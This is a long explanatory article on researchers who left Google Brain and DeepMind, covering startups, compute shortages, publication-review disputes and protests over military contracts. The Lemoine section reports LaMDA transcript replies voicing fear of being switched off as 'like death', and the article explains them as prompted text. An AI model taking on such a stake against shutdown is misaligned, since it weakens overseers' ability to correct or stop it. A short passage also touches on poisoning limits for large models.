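# Researchers who left Google DeepMind and Google Brain and said why

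## Google's AI labs and the researchers who left to build elsewhere

Google has had two large AI research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Brain started inside the company in 2011 as a small group working on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Brain's researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision, while DeepMind's managers set more of the direction. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two labs into Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models.

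Some researchers resigned from these labs, and Google dismissed others. In at least one case, the two sides still disagree about which happened. Google announced that it had accepted the researcher's resignation, and the researcher replied that they had not resigned.

Researchers who leave may have reasons not to criticize Google publicly. Confidentiality terms usually outlast the job and cover unreleased models and internal arguments. A researcher who moves to a competitor has to consider the new employer's interests, and one who still holds shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, has little to gain from criticizing it. Founders may also still need Google. Two companies that senior DeepMind researchers left to run in 2026 get computing power from Google, and Alphabet has invested in one of them. A warm farewell is therefore weak evidence that a researcher had no complaints. Unnamed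 employees can speak more freely, but readers cannot tell what they have at stake.

### The Transformer authors and Noam Shazeer

Researchers who left Google's AI labs have most often founded or joined another company. Former Google Brain researchers helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers at Google, introduced the Transformer, a neural network design that processes the words of a passage together and learns how they relate to each other. Nearly all of today's large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language) use it.

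*Attention Is All You Need* had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Jakob Uszkoreit started Inceptive, a biotechnology company, and Illia Polosukhin started NEAR, a blockchain project. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and then Essential AI. Nvidia hired Essential AI's team, including Vaswani, in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

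Noam Shazeer, the eighth, has left Google twice. Shazeer joined the company in 2000 and later helped build LaMDA, an early chatbot based on a large language model, with a colleague, Daniel de Freitas. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, written for *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) reports that Shazeer left in frustration because Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product. In 2021 Shazeer and de Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play invented characters. Shazeer is also suspected of writing an anonymous memo before that first exit. The memo, which later leaked, criticized Google as too bureaucratic and risk-averse to beat smaller AI rivals, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 seemed to support that criticism.

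In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and Shazeer returned with part of the team to co-lead the development of Gemini. On June 18, 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. "It was a difficult decision to move on," he wrote in a post quoted in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Google said it was grateful for his "meaningful contributions", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

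Shazeer had a clear grievance when he first left Google, but he has not stated a reason for leaving the second time. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google was still bureaucratic and risk-averse, so it is plausible that the old complaint applied again, though Shazeer has not repeated it in public. It is hard to tell whether money was a motive. He had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, but OpenAI was preparing to go public, and an early stake in it could be worth far more.

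### Founders from DeepMind

Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, moved to a policy post at Google at the end of 2019. He left in early 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, which built a conversational assistant called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff. Google did much the same with Character.AI a few months later. Suleyman was still CEO of Microsoft AI in August 2026, according to Gizmodo.

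Arthur Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 to found Mistral AI in Paris with two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Dani Yogatama of DeepMind and Yi Tay of Google Brain started Reka with several colleagues at about the same time. Both companies build their own language models, and Mistral now competes with DeepMind for recruits. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI staff through public information. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Mistral and Anthropic had gained the most.

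Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and then on Gemini, said he left because he thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text. He and Laskin expected the next advance to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. "It wasn't clear that Google or DeepMind would take this path back then," he said in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. He described a specific disagreement, though he was speaking two years after he left and had a company to promote.

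### David Silver and learning from experience

David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and was central to AlphaGo and its successors. In January 2026, DeepMind told staff that he was leaving after nearly 13 years. He had spent the previous months on sabbatical and never formally returned, according to *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). His friend, the entrepreneur Geordie Rose, had set up Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director on January 16, 2026.

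Silver argues for a different kind of AI because the way developers train language models ties them to what people already know or approve of. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people have written. In post-training, it learns from rewards, which often come from people who rate its answers. Silver's side often cites AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning. If human experts had been rating moves, they might well have marked it down and trained the program not to play it. Silver concludes that an AI has to act, see what happens and learn from that to get past human knowledge. On a podcast in April 2025, he said such a method would require AIs "to actually figure things out for themselves".

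AlphaGo is slightly flawed as an example because the version that beat Lee began by imitating human games and only then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which came later, used no human games and became stronger, so it is better evidence for Silver's view. But science mostly lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, so someone has to build the setting in which the AI acts and decide what counts as success. Ineffable is nevertheless trying the harder approach, which Huang and Lin summarize as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia.

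None of this amounts to a quarrel with Google. DeepMind produced the podcast on which Silver set out his view, and a spokesperson for the lab called his contributions "invaluable". He spoke to friends of returning to the "awe and wonder" of work on the field's hardest problems, according to a person familiar with his thinking. This account is second-hand, but it fits everything he has said in public.

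Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable in April, at a valuation of about $5 billion. It was the largest first funding round any European company has had. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that by September four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined him with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The company gets computing power through a partnership with Google Cloud.

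### John Jumper and the AlphaFold team

John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic within two days of Shazeer's post. Jumper led the work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and he and Hassabis shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In an affectionate farewell, Jumper wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the team six months after his PhD. Hassabis replied that their work had "changed the world", and a spokesperson said DeepMind was grateful, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper gave no reason for leaving, and neither he nor Anthropic said what he would do there.

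Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times over four years, doubted that money was the motive and guessed that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Some evidence supports that guess. In April Anthropic had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup with fewer than ten employees, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had talked of doing more in biology. At DeepMind, the AlphaFold group was breaking up. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left, by Zeki's count. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the previous year.

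But only some of them moved to Gemini projects. Others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Zeki's figures even showed DeepMind gaining ground in machine learning for science. Science faced more competition for attention inside DeepMind than it used to, but DeepMind had not given it up. Only Jumper can say how much that competition affected his decision.

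### Jeff Dean, Discovery Loop and the change at the top

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, was leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop. Three senior colleagues went with him: Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built Google's early computing systems with Dean; Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at DeepMind. The same afternoon, Google announced that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind and becoming its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still runs Isomorphic Labs.

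Google treated Dean's exit as friendly. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote in a memo that Dean wanted "to try something new". Pichai and Hassabis published their memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. GeekWire reported that Google became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power for at least the first year.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Dean told *The New York Times* that it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Ghemawat gave a technical reason for building elsewhere. He said Google's computing infrastructure suits consumer apps and advertising, and research makes very different demands on it. *谷歌“第30号员工”Jeff Dean携三位科学家集体出走，Gurley开出药方*,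 an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports his explanation. It also quotes Dean as saying that he had begun to think seriously about the idea only about five weeks earlier, so his decision does not seem to have come from a long grievance.

The company's first months support what Ghemawat said. It aims to automate the research cycle of proposing an experiment, building and running it, judging the result and repeating. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the team began building its own version control, file system, scheduler and coding tools within days of the launch, which gave it complete control over when and where experiments run. By December 2 it had run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which AI agents try to improve the company's own models and infrastructure. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more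 capable AI systems, which then do the same. Dean also says his people are at least ten times as productive as those the team has seen elsewhere. He cites "various metrics" but names none, so the figure is best read as a recruiting pitch. The company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion, some of it from Alphabet.

Accounts of Hassabis's move differ more. In his memo, he wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, came close. Two people familiar with his thinking gave a similar account in Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). They said that nobody had pushed him out, and that he had found little satisfaction in the work of a technology executive and had been passing it to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief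 technology officer. Google told Axios that his move and Dean's were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own. Three DeepMind engineers, who spoke anonymously to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, thought this meant that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A spokesperson denied it and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy. Hassabis may have been glad to hand over the job, and DeepMind may still have lost some independence when he did.

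### Chips, deadlines and shares

The farewell posts of 2026 are gracious and contain almost no complaints. Current and former staff, some of them named, had plenty.

The most concrete complaint was a shortage of computing power. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, a Google researcher, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem, concluded that he would never get enough chips for it inside Google, and left to found Elorian, a startup for visual reasoning. He and Anna Goldie, another former researcher, told Bloomberg that each researcher in the old Google Brain had credits to spend on chips in an internal market, and that colleagues borrowed one another's credits overnight or during vacations. Later, large training runs took priority. Dai said that one of them led Google to pause some research projects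 for about three months in 2024, and that some people gave up on their work. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the startup Goodfire, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models against their own interests because they may otherwise get no chips.

Google's sale of the same chips to competitors caused resentment. Its cloud business rents them to Anthropic, among others, and a source told CNBC that allocations inside the company could change with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google told Bloomberg in a statement that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating computing power, which balances the needs of current customers against long-term research.

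Goldie's own case suggests that the amount of computing power matters less than who controls it. When she was about to leave DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, Google offered her more computing power. She left anyway, and says she now has about as much as Google offered, but she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August, and DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab had neglected coding in the summer of 2025 while its rivals pulled ahead. One said that 60-hour weeks were normal and that "people do burn out." Another said colleagues were "hopping over to pre-IPO labs", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, where shares granted before a stock market listing could make an employee very rich. Alphabet has been public since 2004 and cannot offer that, although it paid some staff large bonuses to stay. Nolan spoke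 to only a handful of people, and those with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But they were right that the model was late, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve at coding. The spokesperson said of the departures that people move between technology companies all the time and that Google wants those who share DeepMind's mission.

DeepMind still hires more researchers and engineers than it loses, but Zeki estimates that the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the twelve months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The hope of a stock market listing cannot explain the moves to Meta, which has been publicly traded since 2012. Meta's cash offers, which staff also mentioned to Nolan, probably explain many of those moves.

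## Disputes over what researchers may publish and say

Most of the founders praised Google when they left. Between 2020 and 2023, other researchers left or lost their jobs after disputes with the company over particular papers and transcripts. Several of these disputes are unusually well documented because the people involved leaked, published or filed in court their correspondence.

A Google researcher needs internal approval, known as publication review, before publishing a paper under the company's name. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research at the time and left in August 2026, told staff that the company required two weeks for the review. In practice reviewers seem to have been less strict. Nicolas Le Roux, then at Google Brain in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that they had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. In 2020 Google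 added another check, for sensitive topics. Reuters reported that December, in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

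### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. In 2020 she and six co-authors, four of them also at Google, wrote a paper about the risks of large language models and submitted it to a conference.

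The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) begins with energy use. It cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It adds that the people most exposed to climate change often benefit least from the models. For example, nobody was building comparable systems for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, where much of the land may be under water by 2100.

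They also worry about training data that nobody has examined. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages by and for gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Bender and Gebru propose budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

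They also warn that people mistake fluent text for understanding. They say a language model learns which words tend to follow which but has no access to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text written by people. They call such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". As an example of the harm, they describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". The parrot label fits current models much less well than those of 2020, since current models can work through long and unfamiliar problems, but the warning about readers does not depend on the label.

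Gebru described the review in an email to colleagues, which Platformer printed in full, along with Dean's reply, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started writing it, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, the staff only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by November 27. Google would also have accepted removing its employees' names. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document but could not tell her who had written them. She answered them in writing and says the only reply was another order to retract.

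Gebru then set conditions for staying, which are known mainly from Dean's summary. She wanted to know whom Dean and Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Brain, had consulted, and exactly what each person had said. Dean wrote that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". At about the same time, she sent her email to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," she told people who were working on diversity, because no leader faced consequences for missing the targets. She advised them to hold leaders accountable and to seek outside pressure, for example from Congress.

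On December 2, 2020, Google cut off Gebru's account. According to VentureBeat, she said the company had fired her for sending an email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" and had told her team that it accepted her resignation, which she said she had not offered. "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," she tweeted, as quoted in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*. Jeff Dean wrote to staff the next day, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

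Gebru and Google agree on most of what happened. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them. But her departure was closer to a firing than to a resignation, because she had left the date open and Google made her departure immediate, giving her conduct as the reason.

Dean objected that the paper had reached reviewers a day before the deadline, that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments, and that it "ignored too much relevant research", meaning newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The published version lists 158 works and covers several ways of shrinking a model, but the authors revised it after the dispute, so it doesn't show what was in the draft the reviewers read.

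Dean had a point about the energy figure. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that the search behind the 284-tonne estimate had actually emitted about 3.2 tonnes, roughly 88 times less. The original estimate came from researchers outside Google, who had to guess because Google had run the search without publishing its energy use. They assumed that it had used ordinary hardware in an average data center and had trained full-sized models, when it had used small ones. But a revision could have corrected the figure, so the error hardly explains an order to withdraw the whole paper.

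The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, and the acknowledgments state that some of the seven authors "were required by their employer to remove their names". By December 15, 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Sundar Pichai apologized to staff for the doubts her exit had raised about their place at the company and promised a review.

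### Margaret Mitchell and the aftermath

Mitchell, who had founded the Ethical AI team, defended Gebru openly. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her account after she reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It fired her on February 19. Google said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

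Both accounts may be true, since someone collecting evidence of discrimination can break a security rule while doing it. Google never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was or whether the company would have fired a less troublesome employee for it.

That same day Dean told staff that, following the internal review of Gebru's exit, Google would revise how it handled research papers, involve its personnel department more closely in sensitive departures and link senior managers' performance reviews to diversity goals. Google did not publish the review's findings. A week later Reuters reported that teams would get a questionnaire to help them judge a project's risks early. This could alert researchers to problems sooner, but the company would still decide whether they could publish.

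Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager at Google Brain, resigned in April 2021 after about 14 years. He published no reason, and his farewell email, as Reuters and Bloomberg reported it, mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. Many people inferred that he was leaving in protest. That is a reasonable guess, because he had written on Facebook in December that he was stunned by what had happened to Gebru, and in February Google had moved the Ethical AI team out of his organization. He soon joined Apple.

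Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, explained why she left in *On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint*, a public letter of February 2022. She argued that Google's problems with race came from how the organization worked, from whom it promoted to how it treated people who complained, so replacing a few bad managers would not fix them. She joined the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded two months earlier to study AI without a technology company's money or approval.

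### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-layout paper

A year after Mitchell's dismissal, another dispute over publication review led Google to fire Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google Research. The dispute concerned chip layout, the placement of a chip's large blocks, such as memory, which affects its speed, size and power use. In a June 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, including Dean, reported that an AI system could produce layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

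The method, which Google now calls AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's blocks one at a time on a grid. It gets a higher reward for shorter wires and less crowding. It can train on other chips first, which is supposed to help it with a new one.

Part of Chatterjee's job was to find out whether AlphaChip was good enough to commercialize. His team compared it with RePlAce, a program from academic researchers, and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes many small random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts fewer of the bad ones over time. Their draft paper, "Stronger Baselines", reported that RePlAce's wirelength was 26% better than AlphaChip's, with about 100,000 times less computation. Even after 48 hours of training on the same chips and six more of fine-tuning, AlphaChip did worse than six hours of annealing. The team thought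 AlphaChip's coarse grid was part of the reason, because it spread small blocks too far apart.

Google refused to let them publish, and then fired Chatterjee. He sued for wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accuses the company of fraud. He alleges that the AlphaChip team adjusted its method for each design but left competing commercial tools on their default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs crashed, he says, and the team counted those runs as losses. Even so, he told Dean, the many versions of Google's method together came first on only 13 of 20 designs. He feared that the claims would mislead shareholders and "Company S", his name for a chip-software company that was negotiating a cloud contract with Google worth about $120 million.

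Chatterjee took this to his managers in 2020 and to Pichai in June 2021. In between, Google gave him a written warning for "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" and lowered his performance rating. Eli Collins, the vice president who delivered the warning, had defended him five months earlier as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. On March 23, 2022, a committee rejected the draft for good, and Chatterjee said he would go to Pichai and Alphabet's board. He dates his firing to May 23, which cannot be right because he sued on May 6. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) puts it in March.

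The documents Chatterjee quotes are better evidence of exaggeration than of fraud. In March 2021 his team ran a study meant to reconcile the two sides. Annealing and Google's method did about equally well on most blocks, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the AlphaChip team repeated the experiments and got consistent results. So Google had reason to tone down its claims before the *Nature* paper came out, but researchers can overrate their own method without meaning to deceive anyone. Chatterjee also gets at least one fact wrong. He alleges that Google's first paper on the method included no comparison with annealing, but *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports one.

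Google told *The New York Times* in 2022 that it had dismissed Chatterjee "with cause", that it stood by the *Nature* paper, and that the draft had not met its standards. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) gave the fullest answer in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They write that they sent the committee short scripts with which their method beat the draft's annealing results. They also say that Chatterjee admitted to a Google investigator that he only suspected fraud and had no evidence of it. Chatterjee denies saying so. He also objects that the committee's chairman reported up to Dean, an author of the *Nature* paper.

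In July 2023 a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out the suit. The ruling let the case go on but did not decide whether there had been fraud. Press coverage seems to stop there, with no reported trial or settlement.

Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that *Nature* warned readers in September 2023 that critics had questioned the performance claims in Google's paper, and the next day withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego. Kahng had tested the method and found that human experts and annealing usually beat it. A year later *Nature* removed its warning, and Google said the journal's investigation had "found entirely in our favor", according to Data Center Dynamics. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of the paper's main critics, replied that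 none of the major concerns had been addressed.

Goldie and her co-authors complained that Kahng's group had skipped the preliminary training and used too little computing power. Kahng's group ran the tests again, starting from the trained model that Google had released in August 2024 and giving it twice the recommended number of training rounds. The updated version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports that annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. AlphaChip did better in six of nine on a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines. On one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours and annealing used 896, while a commercial tool used fewer than three and produced the shortest wires.

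These results are for public designs. The *Nature* results came from Google's own chips, and as of November 2025 the company had not released all the data and code. Google says it uses AlphaChip in chips across Alphabet, and it may work well there. But on the evidence outsiders can check, the older methods are usually as good or better, and they use far less computing power.

### El Mahdi El Mhamdi and the limits of secure models

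El Mahdi El Mhamdi worked part-time at Google Brain while he taught at the École Polytechnique in France. In 2022 he and colleagues wrote *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through his university, according to an April 2023 *New York Times* article, *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. He resigned in early 2023 and gave "research censorship" as one reason. Geoffrey Hinton left a few months later to speak freely about AI's dangers.

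"Safety" in the paper means privacy and resistance to sabotage. The argument combines known mathematical limits on learning from data. To protect privacy, a developer has to limit how much any one person's data can change the model, and the resulting loss of accuracy tends to grow with the number of values the model has to learn. To resist sabotage, the developer has to discount suspicious data. But when honest people differ widely, an unusual honest contributor looks much like an attacker, and discounting both makes the model worse. El Mhamdi and his co-authors conclude that no training method can make a large model as accurate as its developers want and also guarantee its security.

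That conclusion assumes that high accuracy requires a very large model that memorizes much of its data. It also assumes that the data comes from many different people, includes private information, and contains fakes that the developer cannot pick out. Most of these assumptions fairly described models trained on text from the open web. The result would not apply to a developer who used a smaller, vetted collection or accepted less accuracy. The limits also concern worst-case guarantees, and a system without such a guarantee may still be secure enough for many uses. "Impossible" is therefore a strong word for what the paper shows, but Google's reviewers could have let its authors defend the word in public.

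### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, outside both labs, and his case turned on a transcript. In late 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the chatbot that Noam Shazeer had helped build, for discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. He put the case to executives in April 2022, and they rejected it. In June, after Google had placed him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, he published the conversations as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*

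In the conversations, LaMDA's replies describe it as a person with a fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine and an unnamed collaborator disclosed that they had assembled the text from several sessions and edited their own questions for readability. Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Washington Post* article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine had also looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and had talked to congressional staff about what he considered unethical conduct at Google.

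Google fired Lemoine in July. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded", but said it dismissed him for persistently breaking employment and data security rules, including the duty to protect product information. Lemoine did not dispute that he had published the conversations, but he disagreed with Google about what they were. "I call it sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers," he wrote on Twitter.

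Most AI researchers rejected the claim of sentience because of how LaMDA worked. Its developers had trained it on a vast amount of human writing to continue dialogue the way people do, so it would produce text about fear and loneliness whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine also asked leading questions. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and such models tend to produce answers that fit a question's assumptions. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in *The Washington Post* that they had warned Google about this mistake in "Stochastic Parrots".

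This means that LaMDA's words were not evidence either way about whether it had experiences, and Lemoine had little other evidence. He said his opinions about LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs.

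## Military and government contracts

The disputes involving Gebru, Chatterjee and others were over what they could say about Google's technology. Since 2018, employees have also fought the company over its military and government contracts. Staff usually learn of a contract from the press and sign a petition. Management defends the contract or gives it up, and a few people resign. In 2024 Google also fired protesters. Many AI researchers signed the petitions, but most of those who resigned or were fired before 2026 seem to have worked in other roles.

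### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. The military had more footage than its analysts could watch, so the software flagged objects such as vehicles for a person to check. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. The company described its contract as a test on unclassified images and said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only", as Fortune (2018) reported. Opponents replied that the military could use the flagged images to choose targets.

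About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen had resigned. Most never gave their names, so nobody outside Google can say how many worked on AI. Laura Nolan, one of the few who spoke publicly, was an engineer who kept Google's systems running. On June 1, the head of Google Cloud told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

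A week later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It kept the right to do other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

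Demis Hassabis has said that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In July 2018 DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

### Dragonfly and Meredith Whittaker

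In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would have blocked results about human rights, democracy and protest. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness about such projects. Jack Poulson, a research scientist in Google's machine intelligence department, resigned at the end of August. He wrote that he did not want to help weaken protections for dissidents or profit from doing so, and he said about four others had also quit over the project. Google called Dragonfly exploratory, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended it.

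Meredith Whittaker ran a Google program for work with outside researchers and had co-founded New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. She studied AI but did not build it. She organized against Maven and then helped lead the November 2018 walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment. *Google's 'Shadow Workforce' of Contractors Demand Equality in Letter to CEO* (Stampler, 2018) reports that 20,000 employees took part.

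In April 2019 Whittaker and another organizer, Claire Stapleton, told colleagues in a letter that Google was punishing them for organizing the walkout. Whittaker said managers had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Stapleton said they had told her she would be demoted. Ten other employees signed the letter, which accused Google of "a culture of retaliation", as Kowitt (2019) reported. Google denied retaliating and said it often reorganized teams and gave people new assignments. The timing, five months after the walkout, favors Whittaker's account, but Google published nothing that would let an outsider decide. Whittaker resigned that July.

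### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons ban

Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply cloud computing services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract worth roughly $1.2 billion. Some staff feared that Israel's military would use the services, and their protests grew after the war in Gaza began in 2023. Google said the contract was for civilian ministries and did not cover classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence.

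On April 16, 2024, police arrested nine of the protesters occupying Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organizers' count. Google said they had disrupted other people's work and blocked access to its buildings, but the organizers said some had only stood nearby. The fired employees who spoke publicly were mostly software engineers, and none of the best-known was a DeepMind researcher.

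In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter, which *Time* reported in August. They asked management to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to end any such customers' access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to keep such customers out in future. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Several signatories told *Time* that nothing had changed.

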